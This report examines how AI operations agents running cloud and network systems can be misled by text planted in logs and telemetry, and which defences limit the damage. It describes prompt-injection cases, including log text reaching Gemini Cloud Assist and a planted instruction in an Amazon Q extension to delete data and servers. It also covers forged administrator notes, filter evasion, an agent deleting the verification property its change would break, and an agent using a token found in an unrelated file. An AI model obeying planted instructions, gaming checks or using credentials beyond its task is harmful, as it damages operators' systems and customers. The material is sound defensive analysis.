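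Cleaning made little difference to the agent's success rate when there was no attack. Over 36 such runs, the agent succeeded 17 times with AIOpsShield and 18 without it. But the runs covered only two kinds of fault, a wrong port and a missing database user, and neither depended on what a customer had typed. If an unusual customer name crashed a service, the label could hide the evidence the agent needed. Cleaning also does not remove false numbers, so a flood of deliberate errors still looks like a failing service.

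He and Yu's design separates data from instructions. The agent first reads structured facts, such as a service changing from "ready" to "degraded", and must ask separately for free text, which arrives marked as untrusted. A signature shows which machine sent a record and that nobody altered it on the way, but a compromised machine can sign false records. The researchers exclude that case and stolen signing keys. No attack succeeded in 50 trials, but the true success rate could still be about 6%.

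Shah and Kathrotia recommend labelling every piece of information with its source and how far to trust it. Software outside the model has to attach the label, because planted text can include a false one. They cite a study in which one planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The labels must also survive when an agent summarises its notes. If a summary mixes trusted and untrusted material, the software has to treat all of it as untrusted, or the planted text may be trusted more than it should be.

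Adding a defence can make a particular attack more effective. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, marking log fields as data reduced the success rate of forged administrator notes from 68% to 15%. When they also limited the model to a few fixed answers, that rate rose to 33%, although the average success rate across all attacks and tasks fell to 11.8%.

Filters performed poorly because the planted text resembled normal operational writing. The filters that Shah tested detected the same commands once he removed the surrounding log format. Amazon's filter did not inspect the results of an agent's tools. Pasquini and colleagues tried three detectors on their false explanations; two caught none, and the third caught 15%.

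CrossCheck compares the routing controller's information with readings from individual routers. For example, the number of bytes leaving one end of a link should match the number arriving at the other. An attacker would probably have to falsify many readings consistently to deceive it. *HunterAgent* (2026), which reconstructs attacks from computer records, was actually tested against an adversary who knew how it worked. Forged network records reduced its precision by 8.7 percentage points, and comparison with other records partly countered the attack.

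A second source helps only if it tests the disputed claim. In the experiment by Pasquini and colleagues, the errors were real, so checking metrics would have confirmed them without testing the false explanation. An independent check would have had to examine the supposed cause, for instance by comparing the server's actual settings with those given in the log as the cause.

**Restricting actions.** Restricting what an agent can do limits the damage after a deception has succeeded, which the other defences do not. Telling the model only to report is a weak restriction because the model may ignore it, as Llama did. Removing the tools that make changes is much stronger. Shah also recommends human approval for changes and automatic blocking of the riskiest commands, but did not test either. Staff may still act on a restricted agent's bad advice, as in Amazon's retail incident.

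### Has this happened to a real operator?

No cloud, DNS or network operator has publicly confirmed an attack in which planted telemetry or hidden instructions made an operations agent change a live system. The closest known cases are a demonstration on a commercial cloud product and an attack on a coding tool.

*The Trifecta* (2025) describes how researchers at the security company Tenable planted text in a Google Cloud log. When a user asked Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's cloud-management assistant, about the logs, it processed the planted text, which the researchers used for a phishing attempt. The user could see the text only by opening the full details of the log entry. Google has since fixed the flaw, as SecurityWeek reported. The demonstration shows that text planted in a log could reach an AI assistant in a real product, though the attack targeted a user's information, not the infrastructure.

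The other case was a real attack. According to Shah, someone inserted an instruction into an extension for Amazon Q Developer, the coding assistant, telling the AI to delete stored data, shut down virtual servers and remove user accounts from customers' cloud environments. The attacker tampered with the tool itself, so cleaning telemetry would not have helped. Shah does not report that anything was deleted.

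There may be no confirmed attacks partly because few agents have had permission to make changes. Some attacks may also have gone unrecognised, because a manipulated repair can look like an ordinary mistake by the agent. To tell the two apart, investigators would need to know what the agent read, when it read it and who approved the change. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of existing agent logs in which the logs rarely recorded approvals and never recorded times.

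## Technical limits on automated change

A limit built into a control system can block a harmful change whether it comes from a mistyped command, a faulty script or a deceived agent. AWS added such limits after a 2017 outage that began with an engineer's typing error.

### Caps on how much can be removed, and how fast

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) describes a failure of S3, its file-storage service, in Northern Virginia on 28 February 2017. Staff were investigating a slow billing system. At 9:37 AM Pacific time, an authorised engineer following an established procedure ran a command to remove a few servers from a subsystem that billing used. One of the inputs was wrong, so the command removed a larger set of servers than intended. These servers supported two other subsystems, the index, which records where every stored object is, and a subsystem that allocates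 space for new objects and cannot work without the index.

S3 can normally lose a lot of capacity without customers noticing, but this loss forced both subsystems to restart completely. AWS had not fully restarted them in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown enormously in that time, and the restart and its safety checks took longer than expected. Customers could read files again from 12:26 PM, and S3 was working normally by 1:54 PM, 4 hours 17 minutes after the command. For the first two hours, staff could not update individual services' status on AWS's public dashboard because its administration console depended on S3.

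AWS then changed the tool to remove capacity more slowly and to block any command that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. Both limits would protect the hypothetical pool of 100 servers used earlier, which needs 85 to carry its load. If an engineer typed 50 instead of 5, the tool would block the command. If they typed 15, the tool would allow it, but at one server a minute, staff would have 15 minutes to notice and cancel. The tool checks only the number of servers, so the same limits would apply to an agent's request.

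These caps don't block removals that are small but badly chosen, such as removing the only two servers that hold a particular set of data. The minimum can also become outdated. If traffic in the example pool grows from 8,500 to 9,500 units, 85 servers are no longer enough. Two tools acting at once can also take the pool below the minimum. If 95 servers are running and each tool removes 10 at the same moment, each calculates that 85 will remain, but only 75 do.

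The system that Malik describes at a large cloud provider addresses this last problem by checking whether other operations in progress could add to the damage. It also limits how often agents act and how many devices they can affect at once. Malik reports that no action affected more than the system had predicted, but again doesn't say how many actions there were.

A cap on removals works only if it applies to every removal. An agent with general command-line access may find another way to shut down a server, so the cap belongs in the service that carries out removals rather than in the agent's instructions.

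### Staged rollout and partitions

A staged rollout sends a new version to a small part of the system, watches for signs of trouble, and continues if there are none. After its two outages in late 2025, Cloudflare built Snapstone to do this for configuration as well as software. It packages a configuration change, releases it gradually while monitoring the network's health, and rolls it back automatically if something goes wrong. On Workers, the service that runs customers' programs on Cloudflare's network, free customers get each change first. Cloudflare used this process more than 50 times in one week.

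An early stage reveals a fault only if enough requests encounter it. Suppose a new version breaks one request in 100,000 and the first stage handles 20,000 requests. The chance of seeing even one failure is:

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{20{,}000} \approx 18\%$$

The stage would have to handle about 300,000 requests to have a 95% chance of revealing the fault. Even that many requests would not reveal a fault that appears only under particular conditions, like Microsoft's July 2026 defect.

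Partitions limit the damage from faults that get past the early stages. AWS divides services into small independent units called cells. If a service has 20 equal cells, a fault confined to one of them affects 5% of the service's work. AWS says cells also help with recovery, because engineers can fully test the restart of a small unit. After the 2017 S3 outage, AWS immediately began dividing the S3 index further, which it had planned to do later that year.

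Partitions also protected other customers in the ANI-Gamut tests by Bracciale and colleagues. The network gave each customer a separate routing table, so traffic could not leak between two customers even when they used the same addresses.

Partitioning does not protect against faults in anything the partitions share. AWS's three DNS Enactors, for example, ran in separate zones but wrote to the same records. Partitions also need more spare capacity. If the hypothetical pool is split into 20 cells of five servers, each cell carries 425 units, and losing one server leaves the other four with about 106 units each, more than they can handle. Each cell therefore needs a sixth server, which brings the total to 120. The undivided pool could lose any 15 of its 100 servers and still handle the load.

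### Old configurations and rejected requests

Software that receives a bad configuration, or none, can continue with the last one that worked. Cloudflare calls this "fail stale" and now uses it where possible. If its bot-detection software had no earlier configuration to use, it would fail open, letting traffic through without the usual check. For other products, Cloudflare has chosen to fail closed, blocking the traffic. A login service, for instance, should normally fail closed, because failing open would admit anyone.

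The same design lets a data plane keep running after its control plane fails, as AWS's virtual servers did in October 2025. But the software will accept a wrong configuration if it can read it. Old configurations also become less accurate as servers move and credentials expire.

Load shedding, in which servers refuse excess requests, has a limit of its own, because refusing a request also takes some work. Suppose that a server can do 100 units of work per second, serving a request takes one unit and refusing one takes a tenth of a unit. If r requests arrive and the server completes s of them, then:

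$$s + 0.1(r-s) = 100$$

At 500 requests per second, the server completes about 56. At 1,000, it spends all its time refusing requests and completes none. Operators facing a flood of retries therefore also need to block traffic before it reaches the servers.

### Checking a network change before applying it

Network engineers can test some changes on a mathematical model before applying them to any router. Batfish, a widely used tool for this, translates routers' configuration files into logical rules and works out how the network would forward packets, as *Proposal of an Automatic Verification Method for Network Configuration Model* (2025) explains. According to *Network Analysis with Parametric NetKAT* (2026), engineers can use Batfish to find out whether certain packets can reach a given location, what path they take, and how these results differ between two versions of the network.

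Suppose a company wants its public DNS server to stay reachable. It can state this as a property that every new configuration must have:

$$\text{for every } p \in P:\quad \text{reach}(N_{\text{new}},\ p,\ \text{DNS server})$$

P is the set of all possible DNS queries to the server, and N_new is the network with the proposed change. An agent proposes a filter to stop a flood of traffic to a range of 256 addresses, without noticing that the DNS server has one of them. The verifier reports that the property fails and gives an example, such as a query from a particular address that the new filter drops at router A. An engineer who only pinged the server might miss this, because the filter doesn't block the protocol that ping uses.

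Verifiers group packets that the network's rules treat alike, because testing every query individually would be impossible. About 4.3 billion possible source addresses and 65,536 source ports give 281 trillion combinations.

The company may also want the server to stay reachable when a link fails. In a network with 50 links, checking each single failure adds 50 cases, and checking every possible pair of failures adds another 1,225. *Neural language models for network configuration* (2022) lists tools that reduce this work, such as NetDice, which estimates the probability that a property holds without checking every combination of failed links. The same paper describes two tools at Alibaba. Jinjing turns engineers' stated intentions into updates to access rules, and NetCraft uses a single model of the network to manage configuration changes safely.

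A reachability proof covers only the properties someone wrote down. It does not show that links have enough capacity or that the DNS server gives correct answers, so it would not have detected the empty DNS record at AWS. If an agent can edit the list of properties, it can pass the check by deleting the one its change would violate.

The model may also be wrong about how real routers behave. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (2026) cites an earlier paper on this problem entitled *Metha: Network Verifiers Need To Be Correct Too!*

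### AOI: separating reading from writing

The limits above apply to any source of change, but researchers have also built limits specifically for agents. AOI, by Yang and colleagues, divides the work among several agents. The Observer plans the investigation but has no direct access to the live system. The Probe can run only commands that read the system's state. The Executor can make changes, but only with commands on an approved list, and it can have the Probe check the system first. A fourth agent condenses the results for the Observer.

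Yang and colleagues compared AOI with STRATUS, the repair agent from the controlled tests, on AIOpsLab's 13 repair tasks. With the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, AOI solved seven and STRATUS three. They attribute the difference to AOI's separation of reading from writing, but the comparison cannot isolate that effect because AOI also stores and summarises evidence differently, and STRATUS's detection and diagnosis agents are read-only too. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved ten tasks with a simple agent design that lacked this separation.

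The separation is mainly meant to prevent harm, which these success rates do not measure. A planning agent without write access cannot break the system while investigating. But if planted text misleads the Observer, the Observer can still direct the Executor to use an approved command harmfully. For example, an agent allowed to change the number of servers can set it to zero unless another check enforces a minimum.

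*Rebooting Microreboot* restricts its agents further. They can propose only seven types of repair, and software outside the model checks each proposal's target, type of effect and any conflict with other repairs. If the software rejects a proposal, the agent receives the rule that was broken and has up to three attempts to correct the proposal.

### STRATUS: repairs that can be undone

STRATUS lets its agent try a repair and reverses it if the system gets worse. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, borrow the idea of a transaction from databases, where a group of changes either takes effect as a whole or leaves no trace. They measure the severity of a fault as:

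$$\mu = w_1 A + w_2 V + w_3 L$$

A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service commitments and L the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w reflect how much each matters.

STRATUS records the system's state before a repair. Its mitigation agent then runs up to 20 commands, simulating them first where possible. If severity has not increased by the end, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses them, starting with the most recent. STRATUS refuses commands it cannot reverse, or replaces them with safer ones. For example, it moves a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. The table shows three illustrative repairs from the paper.

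| Repair | Severity before, during and after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move work off a machine | 12, 18, 9 | Kept |
| Upgrade software in steps | 15, 22, 11 | Kept |
| Install a faulty version | 15, 24, 30 | Undone, severity back to 15 |

Chen and colleagues prove that severity is never higher after a transaction than before it. STRATUS keeps a transaction only if it did not raise severity, and undoing a transaction restores the earlier state. But the proof does not cover what happens during a transaction. In the last example, severity doubles, and customers use the system in that condition until the undo agent finishes.

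To measure the value of undoing, Chen and colleagues ran three versions of STRATUS with GPT-4o on the 13 AIOpsLab repairs.

| Version | Repairs solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

Retrying helped little unless STRATUS first undid the previous failed attempt. This is good evidence that undoing helps on these tasks, although there were only 13 of them. The full version took more than 13 minutes on average, during which a live service might remain broken.

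The proof's assumptions are hard to meet in production. STRATUS prevents conflicting changes with a lock that controls only its own agents, so an autoscaler or an engineer could still change the same service. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that STRATUS cannot exactly undo changes to every application's data or effects on outside systems. The severity score also has to reflect the harm. If a repair stops a nightly backup without setting off an alert, STRATUS will keep it. STRATUS also keeps useless changes that leave severity the same.

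Few other agents can undo their work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Some of those 27 cover systems that can correct only their own memory, so even fewer cover systems that can reverse effects on the outside world.

### What rollback cannot restore

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for reversing an agent's action exactly. Someone must have recorded the complete earlier state, the agent must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state.

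Restoring a saved copy can destroy later work, even when the copy is perfect. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a second person's edit and then restored the agent's saved copy. This returned the file to its original state and erased the second person's edit. Merging the versions kept that edit when the two changes were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping changes unresolved. In a database test, undoing the creation of a table also erased a row that someone had added later. An operations agent that restores yesterday's network settings could likewise erase a colleague's later, unrelated repair.

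| Action | Usual reversal | What the reversal does not restore |
|---|---|---|
| Remove servers | Start them again | Requests that failed in the meantime |
| Release new software | Reinstall the old version | Data saved in a format the old version cannot read |
| Change a DNS record | Restore the old record | Wrong answers already in resolvers' caches |
| Delete a storage volume | Restore a backup | Everything written since the backup |
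| Reveal a password | Issue a new one | Secrecy of anything an intruder has already read |

A short lifetime on a DNS record exposes more users to a mistake but makes rollback much faster. Suppose a wrong record is live for six minutes before an engineer corrects it, and resolvers' cached copies expire at evenly spread times. With a lifetime of one hour, about 10% of resolvers fetch the wrong answer, but each keeps it for an hour. With a lifetime of one minute, almost every resolver fetches it, but each recovers within a minute of the correction. Averaged across all resolvers, the time with a wrong answer is six minutes in both cases.

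Microsoft had a similar problem with login data on 15 March 2021. According to ZDNet's *Microsoft's latest cloud authentication outage*, automated software removed a security key that staff had marked to keep, and applications stopped accepting logins signed with it. Engineers rolled the system back about two hours later, but applications took time to fetch the restored data, and some storage systems needed an update to clear the wrong entries. The outage lasted roughly 14 hours.

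*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that designers specify in advance how to compensate for each action on an outside system, and require explicit authorisation for any action without such a remedy. However, classifying actions is difficult. Waghmare and Sufi gave draft labels to 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read, they put 115 in the least reversible class. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 labels with help from an AI, he agreed with only 75. Delaying the irreversible step can sometimes make an action reversible. Railway, for example, kept deleted volumes for 48 hours.

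### Delays and defects in the safeguards

A limit that slows harmful changes also slows urgent repairs. With the cap of one server a minute, isolating 40 servers that an attacker controls would take 40 minutes. Operators therefore build faster routes, which have fewer protections. Cloudflare's December 2025 outage came from a change sent through such a route during a security fix. During the Microsoft 365 outage in November 2026, Microsoft applied its repair to large blocks of servers, sometimes more than half a region at once, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. This shortened the outage, but a faulty repair would have affected all the servers in a block together.

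Undo mechanisms for agents also take time. *Cordon* (2026) tested one such mechanism, transactions, on 45 agent tasks. Approving every transaction raised the average time per task from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. Rejecting risky transactions cut the average to 23.6 seconds, because the agent stopped before finishing.

Safeguards on automated changes are also software and can fail. Microsoft normally releases changes to Azure Active Directory, its login service, first to a test group without customer data and then to four more groups over several days. In September 2020, a defect in the release system sent a test update to all the groups at once, according to ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage*. Engineers noticed the problem within five minutes, but automatic rollback failed because the release system's records were corrupt. The engineers had to bypass that system and change the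 configuration by hand.

The main disruption lasted almost three hours, according to Microsoft's analysis, reproduced in MSPoweruser's *Microsoft posts root cause analysis* (2020). In the Americas, only 17% of login attempts succeeded for most of that time. Staged rollout and rollback both failed because they depended on the same release system. A second safeguard therefore adds much less protection when it shares software or data with the first. A login service for virtual machines had separate protection and remained 99.8% available. Microsoft repaired both mechanisms and began to practise rollbacks more often, but it was still extending the new protections to other components when the key-removal software failed the following March.

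The net benefit of a limit depends on how often it prevents an outage and how often it delays a repair. Suppose a limit prevents one four-hour outage every two years and prolongs one emergency a year by 40 minutes. It reduces downtime by an average of 80 minutes a year, a net benefit if the two kinds of outage affect similar numbers of people. AWS and Cloudflare have described their new limits in detail but have not published the figures needed for this comparison.

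## Keeping operators able to reach and stop the system

Some harmful changes will get past the limits built to block them, and people then have to step in. At Facebook and AWS in 2021 and at the Canadian telecom company Rogers in 2022, the fault also left people without some of the tools they needed to repair it.

### Facebook, October 2021: the way in fails with the network

On 4 October 2021, all of Facebook's data centres lost their connections to one another and to the internet. Facebook (2021) traces the outage to routine maintenance on its backbone, the private network that links its data centres. A command meant to check the backbone's available capacity took down every connection instead. A program that audits such commands should have blocked this one, but it had a bug. When Communications of the ACM asked about the audit program, the company said it had nothing to add.

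An automatic safeguard then removed Facebook from the internet. The company's DNS servers are in smaller facilities, which stop announcing the servers' addresses over BGP if they lose contact with the data centres. This rule is sensible when one facility has a bad connection and others can answer in its place. This time all the facilities lost contact and stopped announcing the addresses at once, so nobody outside could reach the DNS servers, although they were still running.

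Engineers could not connect through the normal network or through out-of-band access, a separate path for when the normal one fails. The loss of DNS also broke many diagnostic tools. Facebook sent people to the data centres, where strict security delayed them, and the routers were hard to modify even by hand. Krebs on Security (2021) adds that people inside the buildings could not use internal tools tied to the missing domains. According to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, some employees' digital badges stopped opening doors. Fox Business' *Facebook employees' badges not allowing them in buildings amid outage* reports that security engineers could not enter server areas, but it also relies on the New York Times. Facebook's own account mentions slow entry but not badge failures.

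Richard (2022), in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, says the Facebook outage lasted about six hours. Facebook has not explained why its out-of-band access failed. In a message to a network engineers' mailing list, *Better description of what happened*, Slabbert (2021) asks whether that access depended on the production network, and whether working DNS would have helped by supplying the addresses of key devices.

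### AWS, December 2021: operators lose their monitoring

AWS keeps its monitoring, internal DNS, authorisation and part of its control plane on an internal network, separate from the main network that customers use. According to AWS (2021), at 7:30 AM Pacific time on 7 December an automated action added capacity to a service on the main network. This caused many programs on the internal network to open connections at once, which overwhelmed the devices joining the two networks. A latent defect stopped the programs from waiting longer between retries, as they should have, and the congestion persisted.

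The congestion cut off real-time monitoring, so operators worked from logs. They noticed DNS errors first and had moved the DNS traffic to other paths by 9:28 AM. This helped several services, but the congestion continued and real-time monitoring was still unavailable. The deployment tools ran on the same internal network, which slowed repairs further. Operators also moved cautiously because many customers' applications were still working and a careless change could have broken them. The devices recovered fully at 2:22 PM, 6 hours 52 minutes after the start.

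Customers were also unable to change their DNS records through Route 53 for seven hours, though existing records kept working. A company whose emergency plan was to redirect users by editing a record could not have carried it out.

### Rogers, July 2022: 14 hours to find the cause

Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), written for Canada's telecom regulator, the CRTC, describes a longer loss of access. While tidying router configurations during an upgrade, Rogers staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information some routers passed to the network's core. The core routers had no overload limit, and the excess routing information crashed them. More than 12 million customers lost service, and many could not call emergency services.

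| Time since the change | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | The flood has overloaded all the core routers |
| 47 minutes | The incident manager starts a conference call |
| 1 h 17 min | The technology chief warns two rival operators of possible cyberattacks |
| About 2 h | Staff reach the network operations centre |
| 3 h 56 min | Rogers notifies the emergency-call providers |
| Nearly 5 h | Rogers sends rival companies' SIM cards to remote sites |
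| About 14 h | Engineers identify the cause |
| About 26 h | Rogers has gradually restored services |

The management network, which engineers use to reach routers remotely, ran over the core that had failed. Most staff also relied on Rogers for their own phones and internet, so they struggled to contact one another. Engineers had made several changes that night and could not initially read the failed routers' error logs, so they first suspected the wrong change. They concentrated on the core routers that had crashed, although the mistake was in the routers feeding them.

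Rogers first rated the upgrade high risk, but its risk algorithm took earlier successes into account and had reduced the rating to low by the sixth of seven phases. The low rating removed the requirement for laboratory tests and senior approval. An operator that supervises an AI agent less after a run of successes could make the same mistake if the next task is more dangerous than the previous ones.

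Rogers has since built a separate management network with its own core, bought backup links from other providers and given its incident teams SIM cards from rival networks. Rogers says in a letter on the CRTC's *General Information* page, dated July 2026, that it has carried out all of Xona's recommendations.

### What people need in order to intervene

These outages and those in earlier sections suggest seven conditions, listed here in the order in which operators usually need them.

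| Condition | What it requires | A case where it was missing or at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A warning while there is time to act | Nobody received notice of the quota cut that caused an outage at Google |
| View | Working telemetry and a list of recent changes | AWS lost its monitoring in December 2021 |
| Reach | A path to the equipment and to colleagues | Facebook and Rogers had to send people to their sites |
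| Authority | Valid credentials and permission to use them | Only a few people at Cloudflare had emergency access |
| A working stop | A way to halt the harmful function | Cloudflare's off switch set off an outage |
| A safe state | A service that stays stable with the function off | With AWS's failover off in October 2025, only a person could have moved traffic out of a failed zone |
| A restart | A gradual return to normal load | Microsoft's gateways failed again when traffic returned |

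Because each step depends on those before it, a plan with seven fairly reliable steps can be unreliable as a whole. If each step works 95% of the time and they fail independently, all seven work in only about 70% of outages:

$$0.95^7 \approx 0.70$$

In the three outages above, the steps did not fail independently. At Rogers, one network failure left staff unable to see or reach the network and cut off most of their phones. Operators therefore gain more from separating the steps from the production network and from each other than from making any one step slightly more reliable.

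### Separate paths, emergency access and local copies

Out-of-band access is usually a small second network connected to the control ports of important equipment, often through another telecom company. It is useful only if it fails at different times from the main network. Suppose the main network is down for 0.1% of the year and the second network for 1%. If their failures are independent, both are down together for about five minutes a year. If shared equipment takes down the second network for a tenth of the main network's downtime, both are down together for about 53 minutes. An engineer can look for hidden shared equipment by disconnecting the main network and trying to log in through the second. Attackers could also get in through the second network, so it needs its own protection.

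When one tool fails, operators can sometimes reach the same system through another. During the Azure outage of October 2025, users could not open several administration portals. According to Windows Report's *Massive Microsoft DNS Outage Disrupts Azure and Microsoft 365 Services*, Microsoft advised administrators to use command-line tools instead. Those tools would not have helped if the login system behind them had also failed.

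Emergency access lets engineers reach a system when its login service has failed, or when a rule requires an approval that nobody can give during an outage. Cloudflare protects its own infrastructure with its own security products, so a network-wide outage can lock its engineers out of the tools they need to repair it. InfoQ (2026) reports that such circular dependencies slowed the company's response to past outages. Cloudflare previously gave emergency access to a handful of people, with a limited set of tools. By spring 2026 it had created backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, supported by emergency scripts and proxies.

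Giving more people emergency access makes it more likely that someone can respond, but it also gives thieves more targets. Suppose each person has a 50% chance of being available in an outage and a 0.5% chance per year of having their credentials stolen. With five people, the chance that at least one is available is 97%, and the yearly chance of a theft is about 2.5%. With 100 people, someone is almost certain to be available, but the yearly chance of a theft rises to about 39%. A large outage may still need many people at once, because engineers who know one service may not be able to repair another. Operators can reduce the risk by requiring two people to activate access, having access expire after a few hours, and alerting the security team whenever anyone uses it.

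The protection that kept intruders out of Facebook's systems also delayed its engineers during the outage. The company judged slower repairs a good trade for better security because it needs the protection every day and expects such outages to be rare. That is reasonable when routers can stay down for an hour until a technician arrives, but harder to justify for a network that carries emergency calls.

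A cheaper precaution is to keep local copies of device addresses, repair instructions and essential programs on machines that work without the company's DNS or file storage. But the copies go out of date, and an old address list can lead someone to the wrong router. A laptop that holds credentials is also a target for theft. Operators who give an agent access to their files should keep emergency credentials out of its reach, since the agent at PocketOS found its token in a file unrelated to its task.

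Manual procedures depend on the fewest working systems. AWS staff could still read logs without their monitoring, and Rogers technicians could connect to a router in person. But these methods are slow, have no automatic check for typing errors, and require staff who still know how to do the work.

Automatic rollback can help when nobody can reach the system. Some routers return to their previous configuration unless an engineer confirms the change within a set time, so an engineer who accidentally cuts off their own access only has to wait. Rogers had not turned this feature on. Xona Partners could not determine whether it would have helped. It would not have helped if someone had confirmed the change before the damage appeared.

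### Switching off one function

An operator rarely wants to turn off all automation, because the healthy parts are keeping the service running. After its December 2021 outage, AWS disabled the scaling actions that had caused it and left the rest of its automation running. It could do this safely because its systems already had enough capacity. Google's off switch for its quota check in June 2025 was similarly selective.

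An off switch is also software, and it can fail when staff use it in a situation they haven't tried before. Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 began when engineers used an off switch to disable some test rules for its firewall. Cloudflare had used this switch successfully in earlier incidents, and the engineers followed the standard procedure. But nobody had ever applied it to a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The software correctly skipped that action, then failed when it looked for the action's result, which did not exist. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) treats this as a case of harm from a system designed to improve reliability.

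This switch took effect worldwide within seconds, but not every emergency requires that speed. If a function is crashing servers everywhere, switching it off everywhere at once is worth the risk. The incompatible test rules at Cloudflare were a smaller problem, and turning them off on a few servers first would probably have revealed the bug.

Stopping a function can also create a backlog. During the December 2021 outage, AWS operators turned off delivery for EventBridge, which passes messages between programs, to reduce the load on the congested devices. They turned it back on two hours later, but messages arrived late for another 4 hours 5 minutes. If messages arrive at a steady rate a and the system can deliver them at rate c, the time needed to clear the backlog is:

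$$t_{\text{clear}} = t_{\text{stop}} \times \frac{a}{c-a}$$

By this estimate, EventBridge was delivering messages about 1.5 times as fast as they arrived. With only 10% spare capacity, clearing a two-hour backlog would have taken 20 hours. An operator deciding whether to pause a function needs to account for the time it will take to clear the backlog afterward.

Restarting everything at once can cause a second outage. Power use at individual Facebook data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts. A sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems and overloaded caches, so engineers increased the load gradually. Rogers limited how fast phones could rejoin its mobile network, a lesson from its April 2021 outage.

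### What it means to stop an AI agent

Switching off an operations agent stops it from making new decisions, but work it has already started may continue. Suppose an agent is moving a service from data centre A to data centre B. It starts servers at B, changes a DNS record to redirect users there, and queues a command to shut down the servers at A. Staff notice that B is failing and switch off the agent. If the queue keeps running, the servers at A shut down a few minutes later, leaving users with no working servers.

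| What staff have to stop | How they can stop it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's next decision | Switch off the agent | Commands it has already sent |
| Queued commands | Pause the queue and inspect it | Commands that are already running |
| A new desired state in Kubernetes | Restore the earlier description | Changes already made to running programs |
| The agent's access | Block its credentials at every service | Access it has given to other accounts |

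Revoking credentials may not work immediately. Many systems issue temporary credentials that stay valid until they expire, so an agent whose credentials last an hour may be able to act for up to an hour after staff refuse to renew them. A service that checks every request against a list of blocked users can stop the agent sooner if the list is up to date. The outage may also affect the authorisation system. In December 2021, the AWS service that issues temporary credentials was slow until 4:28 PM, two hours after the network had recovered. A similar fault could delay an attempt to cut off an agent, so operators also need a way to block its network connection.

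An immediate stop can also prevent useful clean-up. The undo agent in STRATUS, for example, needs write access to reverse a failed repair. If staff revoke all of STRATUS's credentials mid-repair, they have to undo the changes themselves. Staff can instead block new repairs first, hold the queue, and let the undo agent finish under separate credentials while someone watches. If an attacker may have manipulated the agent, or nobody understands what it is doing, cutting off all access is safer.

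Whoever takes over needs a list of the agent's changes with their times, the commands still waiting or running, and the evidence behind its diagnosis. Software outside the agent should write this record as the work proceeds, because a model that has stopped cannot produce it and any explanation it gives later may be wrong. Rogers' engineers lost hours partly because they had several recent changes to consider. An agent that has tried a dozen repairs could leave engineers with even more changes to consider.

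There appears to be no public account of an operator testing how to stop an operations agent partway through a live repair. The evidence for these precautions comes instead from conventional automation and from how agents work.

### When the agent itself is unavailable

An agent can also become unavailable during an outage because its model, its network path or a tool it uses has failed. During the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported trouble with the connectors between their AI products and Microsoft's services, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026). An agent that relied on such a connector to read repair documents or staff emails could have lost access to them even if its model was working. Anthropic also had its own outage that month.

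Losing an agent that only gives advice slows an investigation, but an agent with write access may become unavailable between two steps of a repair, leaving the repair unfinished. Software outside the agent can apply the same rule as the routers described above, reversing any change the agent doesn't confirm within a few minutes. This protects against a lost connection, but not against an agent that confirms a bad change.

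Operators may also face far more work when automation fails. If the written rules that repair most network anomalies at Alibaba Cloud stopped working, operators would have almost 13 times as many anomalies to handle. A company that replaced staff with an agent would have the same problem whenever its model provider went down, and might have too few people left to do the work. A second model from another provider helps only if the agent can reach it by a different path and staff have tested it with the same tools.

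Operators' emergency access should not depend on the agent. Letting an agent use the out-of-band network would help it when the main network fails, but a mistaken command could then cut off the operators' last way in. Operators can avoid this by giving the agent read-only access to the out-of-band network, or none.

### Drills and deliberate failures

Companies can discover many of these problems before an outage by turning systems off on purpose. Facebook's "storm" drills take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. Staff usually know in advance, but SiliconANGLE (2016) reports that the team once forgot to warn other offices, and the traffic problems surprised them. The drills helped Facebook restart safely in October 2021, but they had never simulated the loss of the entire backbone, so they did not reveal that the company would lose both ways into its data centres.

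Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes a more severe drill, in which the company cuts power to a whole region at once. Engineers began with regions that did not yet serve users and with "shadow" copies of production regions. They then tested their newest and smallest production regions, and finally large ones that held critical storage and AI work. This gradual approach limited the harm the drills could cause.

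On 18 November 2021, Dropbox tested the loss of its most important location by unplugging the three data centres in the San Jose area one by one. Dropbox's *That time we unplugged a data center to test our disaster readiness* explains that most of the company's services had developed in San Jose, close to the San Andreas Fault. *We unplugged a data center to test our disaster readiness*, a summary of Dropbox's account, reports that the company passed its 30-minute target without any effect on global availability. Some internal services suffered, which matters if staff need them during a real disaster, when the data centres would be down for more than half an hour.

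These drills mostly tested whether the service would survive, but Cloudflare has also tested whether operators could reach the system. After exercises with small teams, it held a drill on 7 April 2026 in which more than 200 staff practised its emergency procedures. Cloudflare has not published how many succeeded or how long they took.

Tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined outage, are cheaper but can miss physical obstacles. Rogers' drills before its July 2022 outage did not reveal that staff would have no phones and that the operations centre would have no backup link. After the outage, Rogers ran more tabletop exercises, and Xona Partners recommended going beyond them.

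A few successful drills say little about how often a procedure will work. If n comparable drills all succeed, the procedure's true success rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as low as:

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

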